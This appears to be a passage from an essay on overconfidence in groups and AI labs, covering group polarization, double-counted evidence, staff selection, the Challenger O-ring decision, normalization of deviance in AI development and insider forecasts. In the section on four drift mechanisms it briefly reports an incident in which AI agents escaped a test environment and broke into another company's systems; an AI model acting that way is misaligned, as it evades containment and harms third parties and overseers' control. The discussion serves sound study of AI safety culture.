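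Discussion doesn't always make plans too optimistic. In the first study in *The planning fallacy and group predictions* (Messervey, 2002), participants overestimated how long an unfamiliar puzzle would take. Participants underestimated the time only in two later studies, where they had an incentive, such as money, to finish quickly, and discussion made those underestimates worse. Experts may also correct each other. In *Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003), software professionals with different backgrounds estimated the work a project would need, and the groups were less optimistic than their members had been individually. People who know different parts of a job can remind each other of tasks they would have forgotten.

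AI research has features of both situations. Its teams face unfamiliar problems and include different kinds of specialists, but they also have strong incentives to finish quickly. The experiments therefore don't show that an AI lab's schedules are too optimistic. Buehler and colleagues suggest that organizations collect individual forecasts and combine them instead of discussing them. This would keep discussion from adding optimism, but it wouldn't remove optimism that everyone already shared.

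### Counting the same evidence twice

People who hear a conclusion from several colleagues can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an analyst at an AI lab writes a memo arguing that the lab is ahead of its rivals. The memo's evidence is worth odds of 2 to 1, so a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that the lab was ahead should raise that to 67%.

A manager who has not read the memo also starts out thinking the chance is even. Over the next week, she hears five colleagues say that the lab is ahead. She doesn't know that all five got the idea from the memo, and she treats each of them as a separate piece of evidence worth 2 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the first two colleagues take her to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and the third takes her to 8 to 1, or 89%. After the fifth, she has

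2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32,

or odds of 32 to 1, which is a probability of 97%. But there is only one memo, and the right answer is 67%. If she did this with a hundred such memos, she would be 97% sure each time and right about 67 times.

The manager's arithmetic would be correct if the five colleagues had each found separate evidence of the same strength. A colleague who had only read the memo could still add information if she had checked its evidence and might have rejected it. The manager's mistake is not asking the five how they know. They can make the same mistake with each other, and if they repeat their new, higher estimates in the next meeting, the memo's evidence will be counted again.

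### Who joins and who leaves

A lab's staff can also agree because of who joins. Suppose half the people in a field believe that AI will soon transform the world and half doubt it. If believers are four times as likely as doubters to join a certain lab, 80% of its staff will be believers on the first day.

Now suppose that 20% of the doubters leave each year, but only 5% of the believers. Of every 100 people who joined, about 69 believers and 10 doubters remain after three years, so 87% of those left are believers. If the lab fills each vacancy from the same field in the same way, the figure is 86%. Nobody has changed their mind and the field is still evenly divided, but to someone on the staff, doubt appears to have faded as the evidence came in.

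These numbers are invented, but they show how large the effect of selection could be and how it could strengthen the other causes of overconfidence. If the lab picks five people at random for a team, there is about a 50% chance that all five are believers. If it picked them from the whole field, the chance would be 3%. So even if managers don't try to exclude doubters, many teams will consist entirely of people who lean the same way, which is the kind of group that polarizes.

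Selection can affect what people at a lab believe about safety as well as about the pace of AI. A researcher who thinks a lab is careless has a reason not to join it, or to leave if she comes to think so later. If she leaves, her former colleagues may agree more strongly that the lab is careful while knowing less about what worried her.

But the staff may also be right. The people who understand a technology best may be more likely both to expect rapid progress and to want to work on it. The even split in the field would then include many people who know less, and the staff's agreement would partly reflect better knowledge. To refute the staff, an outsider would need to know why they believed before they joined, not just that the lab selects believers.

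### Ending the search too early

A group can reach a false consensus even if its members share everything they know, count it correctly and have no initial leaning. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, showed this with a simplified hiring game. Ten managers repeatedly hired from ten groups of candidates and learned whether each hire succeeded. Some managers saw only their own results, while others saw everyone's. Gao and Bai ran the game with simulated managers who updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, with copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and with 2,000 people recruited online.

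| Managers | Rounds | Gain from sharing results when one group was best | Hiring by managers who shared results when all groups were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rational managers | 1,000 | 2.1% | A few groups got over half of all hires, and some got under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 200 | 4.75% | About 80% of hires came from one group |
| People | 50 | 17% | In over 78% of trials, one group got more than half of the final hires |

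When one group really was best, simulated managers who shared results found it about 170 rounds sooner than those who worked alone. When all groups were equally good, sharing results gained the managers nothing but still led them to settle on a few favorites, while those who worked alone hired about 10% of their candidates from each group. Several of the people who saw everyone's results wrote that they had followed the others' choices.

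Early luck can lead a group to agree on a mistaken preference even when nobody is silenced. Suppose candidates from two groups, orange and blue, each succeed half the time, but six of the first ten orange hires succeed and only four of the first ten blue hires do. Managers who work alone see different early results, so some favor orange, others favor blue, and as a group they keep hiring from both. Managers who share results all see the same six and four, so they all favor orange and stop hiring the blue candidates whose results would have shown that blue is just as good.

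If orange really were better, turning to it early would be an advantage. Gao and Bai therefore attribute both the efficiency and the bias of groups to people exploring for less time when they share results. Their later preprint, *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, notes that researchers usually explain the two outcomes differently. In the earlier manuscript, strategies that made managers explore more reduced the bias but did not remove it.

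The game recorded people's choices but not their confidence, and settling on orange did them no harm because the groups were equally good. In science, an early consensus can hold back work on the correct explanation. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) gives the example of stomach ulcers. For decades researchers had two explanations, too much acid or a bacterial infection. Early studies favored acid, an influential one in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on bacteria nearly stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence for infection, which proved correct.

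Singer and Garzino Demo think AI research has narrowed in a similar way. They argue that companies concentrate on making single models larger and more capable because this has worked so well, and neglect teams of AI agents that approach a problem differently. Singer and Garzino Demo may be underrating the companies' reasons, since the favored approach would also succeed steadily if it really were the best. The hiring game shows why insiders would find it hard to tell whether it is, because once everyone has adopted one approach, they get few new results about the others.

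### AI teammates and assistants

AI systems now take part in discussions, and they could make false agreement more or less common. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, published as *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. Eighty students in 33 teams spent about 18 minutes discussing whether to send rescuers up a mountain in a storm. In 16 teams, two students worked with an AI teammate built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The other teams had three students and no AI.

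The AI talked more than anyone else in all 16 of its teams, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The students in those teams also took up each other's ideas less, with an average score for responding to teammates of 0.065, compared with 0.098 in the all-student teams. This may be partly because each had only one other student to respond to. The researchers did not report whether the students became more confident or made worse decisions. Still, a teammate that talks a lot, adds little new information and draws attention away from what others know could make a hidden profile harder to solve.

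*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which a newer model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, did the opposite. Argon had to help a team choose between two landing zones, Alpha and Bravo. Air traffic control reported that Bravo was clear, and the ground liaison mentioned only that Bravo's crew had been in touch. Argon was about to announce a consensus for Bravo when it asked the liaison directly for any private information about either site. The liaison then reported that floodwater had covered a third of Bravo's runway, and the team switched to Alpha. Argon had brought out a fact that only one member knew, which Stasser and Titus's students had mostly failed to do. It passed all six runs of the test.

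An AI teammate's attitude may also matter. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), researchers put 905 people into small groups, some with AI agents instructed to be supportive or contrarian. At the end, participants had to say whether they thought each teammate was a human or an AI. In some groups, one person worked with two supportive agents. If that person took both agents for people, they could think that three people had independently agreed, when only one person had formed an opinion. The researchers surveyed how safe people felt speaking up and how satisfied they were with their team, which is different from how sure they were of their answers.

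Even people who know they are talking to an AI can misjudge how much its agreement should raise their confidence. Suppose a researcher thinks the odds that her plan will work are 2 to 1, and she asks an assistant that endorses 95% of good plans but also 80% of bad ones. Its approval should multiply her odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, which raises her confidence from 67% to 70%. If she wrongly believes that it endorses only 20% of bad plans, she will multiply her odds by almost 5 and become 90% sure. If five of her colleagues then ask the same assistant about the same plan, they will probably all get its approval too, and their agreement will add almost no evidence that the plan will work.

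## The view that routine and divided information hide the danger

An organization can become overconfident even when its people put their doubts in writing and send them to their managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to this view by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she argued that NASA had gradually come to treat a known fault as normal while following its own procedures.

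The fault was in the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between a booster's segments. The second ring was meant to hold if the first failed. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas from the motor to touch the rings.

### The O-rings, flight by flight

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the first warning came in a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown. The booster joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos that his branch chief sent to a superior, and the commission found no reply to either. After shuttle flights began, the joint's O-rings started coming back damaged.

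| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and noted that a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had passed main rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Judged the condition undesirable but acceptable |
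| 51-B, April 1985 | A main ring in the nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches; its backup had lost 0.032 | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Gas had passed main rings in two joints | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from safe practice comes to count as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. After each flight, engineers explained why the damage had not been fatal, and the explanation became the standard for the next flight. Damage that fell within earlier experience no longer seemed to need a solution. When the erosion on 51-B reached nearly twice the supposed maximum, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, concluded that a leak test had missed a bad ring because the test pressure was too low,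 and NASA raised the pressure.

But the leak test added to the problem, because its air pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and gas could then reach them. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could make holes in the putty, but they accepted this because they wanted to be certain that each ring sealed.

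### What reached the people in charge

Vaughan's other main idea is structural secrecy, the way division of labor and hierarchy keep information from decision-makers without anyone meaning to hide it. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels, from the contractors up to headquarters. After shuttle mission 51-C launched with its O-rings at 53°F, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis for a lower-level review and warned that cold made gas leaks more likely. By the top-level review, the analysis had become a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

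The officials at the top two levels also didn't know about the launch constraint, which Mulloy waived six times in a row. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the proposal, but the staff who ran the system mistakenly marked the problem closed five days before the launch.

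On the morning of the launch, a crew checking the pad for ice measured about 8°F on part of one booster. The crew's supervisor told the commission that he did not report the reading because the launch rules set no temperature limit for the boosters.

Some senior people did have the information. In August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing should have led NASA to fix the joint before the next flight. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, recounts that the commission put much of the blame on managers who knew or should have known about the danger and did not act.

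In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) summarize Vaughan's view that the people who approved the launch were competent, sincerely believed it was safe, and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. In her account, the organization had kept giving them information, and ways of interpreting it, that supported their belief that the launch was safe.

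### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. In Thiokol's tests, an O-ring at 100°F had kept contact with moving metal, one at 75°F had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

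That evening the engineers presented their concerns to NASA in a teleconference, which the commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the rings had flown. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that such a limit might delay the launch until April.

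NASA officials later said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The objection had some basis, since gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal experts, said he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

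At earlier reviews, Thiokol had needed to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he didn't notice the change until days later. The engineers could not have met that standard even with perfect foresight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that most of the joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would fail would have been wrong. A serious risk that one joint will fail is still a good reason to wait.

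The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. In the teleconference, people compared only the flights with ring damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The commission also included the flights without damage, which neither Thiokol nor NASA had done. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

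Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, did not tell the officials above them about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy testified that the matter belonged to his level of the hierarchy, which had resolved it. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known.

### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about much more than O-rings. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the high figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from managers. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

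Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 |

Marshall's engineers reported to the managers, yet the engineers' estimate was more than 300 times the managers'. The table also shows that engineers could be optimistic about their own company's product. Feynman did not claim to know whether the managers believed their figure or used it to reassure others, so it is uncertain how much of the gap was overconfidence.

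NASA's managers appealed to the shuttle's record of success, but 24 safe flights could not tell the two estimates apart. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ = 0.79.

If the chance was 1 in 100,000, the probability of that record was almost 1. So the record favored the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should have raised their confidence in the managers' figure from 50% to 56%. The loss of Challenger on the next flight was 1,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure than under the managers'.

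The damaged rings were more informative than the safe landings. Gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under a load it should have carried easily. Such a bridge has no safety factor, he argued, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

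He found the same drift in the main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft, treated a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Cracks kept appearing in the shuttle's blades, and NASA came to count only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition, no engine had failed. The drift in the engines makes it harder to blame the Challenger accident on one careless team.

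### Groupthink or routine?

In *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue*, Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991) interpreted the launch decision as groupthink and added time pressure and leadership style to Janis's model. The testimony partly supports this interpretation. Hardy's reaction and Mason's remark about hats put pressure on the people urging delay. Reinartz acted somewhat like one of Janis's mindguards when he kept the dispute from his superiors. Nobody spoke up when he asked on the teleconference whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation.

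But the engineers still had doubts and did not hide them for the sake of solidarity. Boisjoly argued until his managers overruled him, and he left the room "feeling badly defeated". The people on the call were not a close-knit group either. They worked for a contractor and its customer, at three sites in different states. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, a commercial motive that has little to do with cohesion.

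The evidence from before that night is the best reason to prefer Vaughan's explanation. Groupthink might explain the managers' last half hour, but it doesn't explain why NASA and Thiokol had accepted damaged rings for four years, through written reviews and mostly without a crisis. The engineers had taken part too. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly at normal temperatures, because tests showed that the backup ring would work in the first moments after ignition. An open vote on January 27 would probably have delayed the launch, but the shuttle would have gone on flying with the same joints in warmer weather.

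It is harder to be sure that nobody behaved badly. Lund and Mulloy testified after seven people had died, and both had reason to present themselves as honestly mistaken. Documents from 1984 and 1985 are better evidence. They show managers recording the damage and their reasons for accepting it, which fits sincere belief better than a cover-up. But they don't rule out wishful thinking by people who wanted to keep to a schedule.

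NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, but it later got used to a fault in a different part. When Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA's design requirements did not allow this, but foam had come off on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not get them. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew the parallel with Challenger and found that engineers were again required to prove that something was unsafe. By the end of the program in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

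### Four mechanisms in AI development

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are now drifting as NASA did. They compare Challenger with two other disasters. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, operators had grown used to handling small faults with informal, unreported workarounds. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification that the FAA was supposed to oversee. From these cases and earlier research, they draw four mechanisms of drift: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and erosion of independent oversight. If they are right, a lab is most likely to be overconfident about its ability to run its program safely.

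They argue that competition among labs, and between the United States and China, makes companies treat safety work as an obstacle, so that anyone urging caution has to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. They cite works such as a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, and a 2018 paper by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the risks of talking about AI as a race. These works give reasons to expect pressure, but to show that the burden of proof has shifted to those urging caution, a researcher would need evidence from release decisions inside a lab, like the testimony about the teleconference.

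Barkett and colleagues say that labs take good test scores and trouble-free releases as signs of safety, and that this false assurance makes it harder to argue for stricter standards with each new model. Much of the research they cite shows that AI tests can miss serious faults, but not that a lab relaxed a standard because its last model had caused no harm. Their most concrete example is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident was a visible warning, so it resembles the first damaged O-ring more than a run of safe flights. It would become an example of normalization if OpenAI decided that such escapes were acceptable.

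As evidence of structural secrecy, proponents of this view cite the different teams and incentives inside labs and the safety researchers who quit publicly, saying their companies put products first. These departures are weak evidence of secrecy. If leaders heard the researchers' concerns and went ahead anyway, the problem was how they weighed those concerns.

The evidence on oversight is stronger, because it comes partly from the companies' published policies. Labs write their own safety rules, run the tests and decide how to respond to the results. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft. But "erosion" may be the wrong word for AI, because the FAA had decades of authority to lose, while AI companies started with almost no outside oversight.

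Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, since labs that were learning from experience might also revise their policies and lose some staff. They propose looking at whether a lab changes its safety rules in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or in response to competitors' actions, which would suggest drift. For example, if a company loosened a rule the week after a rival's release, with no new test results, that would be evidence of drift. Researchers could check this using the published versions of the companies' policies, but Barkett and colleagues have not yet done so.

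They name other limits too. Engineers can inspect an O-ring and measure its erosion, but it is often unclear whether odd behavior in an AI model is a fault at all. AI labs are also more aware of the risk than NASA or Boeing was, and several publish a good deal about it. The paper also treats companies and state AI programs as much the same, although businesses and government agencies face different incentives.

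### What disasters cannot show

The most serious limit is that all three cases ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how drift processes work, "not how often they end in failure". They also cite a 2023 review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry it covered, from oil and gas to health care. But if drift is that common and disasters are rare, most organizations that drift must avoid disaster, at least for a long time.

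Suppose 1,000 organizations run dangerous technology for ten years, and 600 of them let their standards slip.

| | Organizations | Disasters | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards slipped | 600 | 10 | 1.7% |
| Standards held | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |

In this invented example, drift more than triples the risk of disaster, but over 98% of the organizations that drift have no disaster. Someone who studied only the twelve disasters would find drift in ten of them and might conclude that drift usually ends badly. They could not tell from those cases alone whether drift raises the risk. If 18 of the 600 drifting organizations and 12 of the other 400 had suffered disasters, the rate would be 3% in both groups, and most disasters would still involve drift.

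The people in Challenger's teleconference compared only the flights with damaged O-rings, so they missed a danger that the flights without damage would have revealed. Researchers who study only disasters may make a related mistake and exaggerate the danger of slipping standards, partly because investigators look much harder for such lapses after an accident. To learn how much slipping standards matter, researchers would need to examine organizations without accidents just as closely. Such organizations rarely open their records as NASA had to in 1986.

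Barkett and colleagues argue that a large AI failure might be impossible to recover from or learn from, in which case even a 1.7% chance of one would be far too high. But that conclusion depends on how bad the failure would be, and the three disasters do not show that AI labs are likely to have such a failure.

### Culture is not a device

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw similar lessons from a wider set of disasters. They describe organizations that underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a hurry, discourage bad news, assume a system is safe if its parts are, and let the people who operate the system take the blame. One of their examples closely resembles the O-ring case. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department then changed a core assumption in its risk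 model, and about two and a half years later rising rates helped set off the run that destroyed the bank.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that an organization can solve such problems by adding a safety culture. They echo the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like "an operating system to be installed". In their view, culture develops out of an organization's history, incentives and distribution of power. A safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to object, but it doesn't determine what happens after the objection. They use Challenger as an extreme case because the engineers were able to object and did, without changing the outcome.

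Barkett and colleagues recommend teaching AI staff about normalization and treating past successes as precedent rather than proof. Kroll and colleagues' reasoning implies that a lab could do both and still launch over its engineers' objections. But the two papers are close on this point, since Barkett and colleagues also want safety staff to have the authority to stop a release. They differ more on which dangers to worry about. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of catastrophe from hypothetical future AI, and illustrate their lessons with systems already in use, such as Instagram, a health-care algorithm and an Uber self-driving car.

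Unlike Barkett and colleagues, they also discuss a practice that usually works. Large internet companies agree in advance on an "error budget", which limits how much failure they will accept. A service with a promised availability of 99.9% can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up that time, its engineers can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Executives can often overrule them, but the companies deliberately make this hard to do. NASA's launch constraint was also a rule set in advance, but Mulloy could waive it on his own authority.

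## The view that AI insiders are confident because they know more

A lab's staff may be confident because they have better evidence than anyone else, although silenced doubt, shared assumptions and routine could each make them too confident. If better evidence explains their confidence, the outsiders who call them overconfident are mistaken, and outsiders have underestimated AI before.

### What insiders can see

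Staff at a frontier lab use new models before the public does, and some models the public never gets. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment of Anthropic was the day a model became available to most employees, which could come well before a launch or without one. Someone who follows only the launches therefore has an outdated view of the lab's progress.

Staff also know more about why the models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR estimates of how quickly its methods were improving, along with details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but would not let METR publish them. Outsiders who extrapolate from public test scores have to guess at this information.

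Early access to models helps insiders most with forecasts about the near future. Suppose staff see each model six months before the public does. Their forecast for next spring then partly describes models they have already used. But a forecast made in August 2026 about the end of 2030 covers 52 months, and they have seen only about 12% of that period. They may still predict the unobserved part better than outsiders because they understand the trend.

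### Outsiders expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The participants were 80 experts in these fields and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

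The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both underestimated progress in AI, but the superforecasters did worse. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
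| Top score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, they would have favored the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by

(21.4 × 25.0 × 43.5 × 8.6) / (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1 × 2.3) ≈ 65 to 1.

All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved in general, and a forecaster who got that wrong was likely to get all four wrong. The results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, with a likelihood ratio somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1. The experts did not forecast especially well either, since on average they gave these outcomes only about a one in four chance.

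This record only partly supports the insiders' case. The institute chose its experts for their knowledge of a field, not for access to unreleased models. Their lead over the superforecasters suggests that understanding AI helps people forecast it, but doesn't measure what working inside a lab adds. The tournament also ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and forecasters have had plenty of time since to correct themselves.

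The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) has since recruited a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy, and planned to consult them about once a month. Regular forecasts from the same people could show whether they expect more of AI as it improves, which a single tournament cannot show.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions about AI's future. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) published the results in October as *The AI expectations gap*. They chose Anthropic's staff as a comparison to show how the future looks to the people closest to the technology, who build and use frontier AI every day.

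The first questions covered eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents predicted when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now but disagreed about what it will be able to do in 2030.

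| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
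| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. Nobody in either survey forecast economic growth directly. At 5.4% a year, an economy doubles in about 13 years, and at 17.1% it doubles in less than four and a half. Answers about how much time AI saves accounted for more of the difference than answers to any other question.

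Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, but don't seem to have different theories of the labor market. To explain the staff's expectations, they cite a study Anthropic published the same day on changes in employment and productivity inside the company.

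The agreement between staff and the public about today's AI counts somewhat against the view that staff know more because they have seen better models. If access to unreleased models were the main difference, staff would probably rate current AI higher than the public does. Staff may have answered with public models in mind. Or their advantage may come from how they use AI, which would fit the large difference between the time savings that staff and the public report.

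The two surveys used different methods. The staff poll covered all departments over four days, and Anthropic did not weight the answers. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed the public through an opt-in online panel, weighted the answers to match the population, and asked half of the adults about 2027 instead of 2030. Between 12% and 21% of adults answered "don't know," depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If the same proportion were unsure about a Nobel-level discovery, 31% to 34% of all adults would have expected one, not 39%. Staff could skip questions but could not answer "don't know."

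None of these differences is likely to explain a gap of 52 points. The public's answer has also begun to move toward the staff's. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%, the largest change in any answer. This shift is consistent with staff having learned something before the public did, but a single change within a few weeks could have many other causes.

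### Knowledge, selection or money

Staff may expect rapid progress because of what they have seen at work. They may also have expected it before they applied, since people who believe in a technology are more likely to want to build it. Or they may expect it because it would make them rich. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is now a public company worth $1 trillion. Employees who own its shares stand to gain if AI keeps advancing and businesses pay for it.

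A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. If 90% of the staff already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they joined, working at Anthropic would have changed almost nobody's mind. If only 40% expected it, working there would have persuaded about half the staff. The survey would find 91% in August 2026 in both cases, because it recorded only what staff believed at that point. Financial interest can also influence answers without making anyone dishonest, since an employee can answer sincerely after years of finding good news about AI a little easier to believe than bad news.

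The link between time saved and expectations has the same weakness. The claim that staff finish tasks in a quarter of the time comes from their own impressions, and people who expect a lot from AI may notice its successes more than its failures. If the claim is accurate, staff know something the public doesn't.

Even if knowledge fully explained insiders' confidence, the survey would only support the belief that AI will advance fast. It had no question about whether Anthropic would make those advances before its rivals. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may think that one of Google's models will make it, and may also think that no lab, including Anthropic, is ready to run such a system safely. Sacher and colleagues also note that the staff's answers are not the company's plans or its official forecast.

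### Predictions that have come due

Nobody can check a belief about 2030 yet, but lab leaders have made some predictions with earlier dates. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, and admitted the company might fail.

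| Prediction or goal | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | September 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| AI may write essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2026 | Missed for the industry, nearer the mark at Anthropic |
| An intern-level AI researcher (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Depends on the meaning of "intern" |
| Llama may become the most advanced model that year (Zuckerberg) | End of 2025 | Missed |

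Amodei's prediction was too early for the industry as a whole. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI was generating about half of the new code at Google, one of the companies best placed to use it. The prediction looks better at Anthropic. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 risk report that Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into its products. Amodei may have made the common insider's mistake of expecting a change in his own office to happen everywhere at once. He was still right about the direction, and in 2025 it would have been more accurate to believe him and add a year or two than to ignore him.

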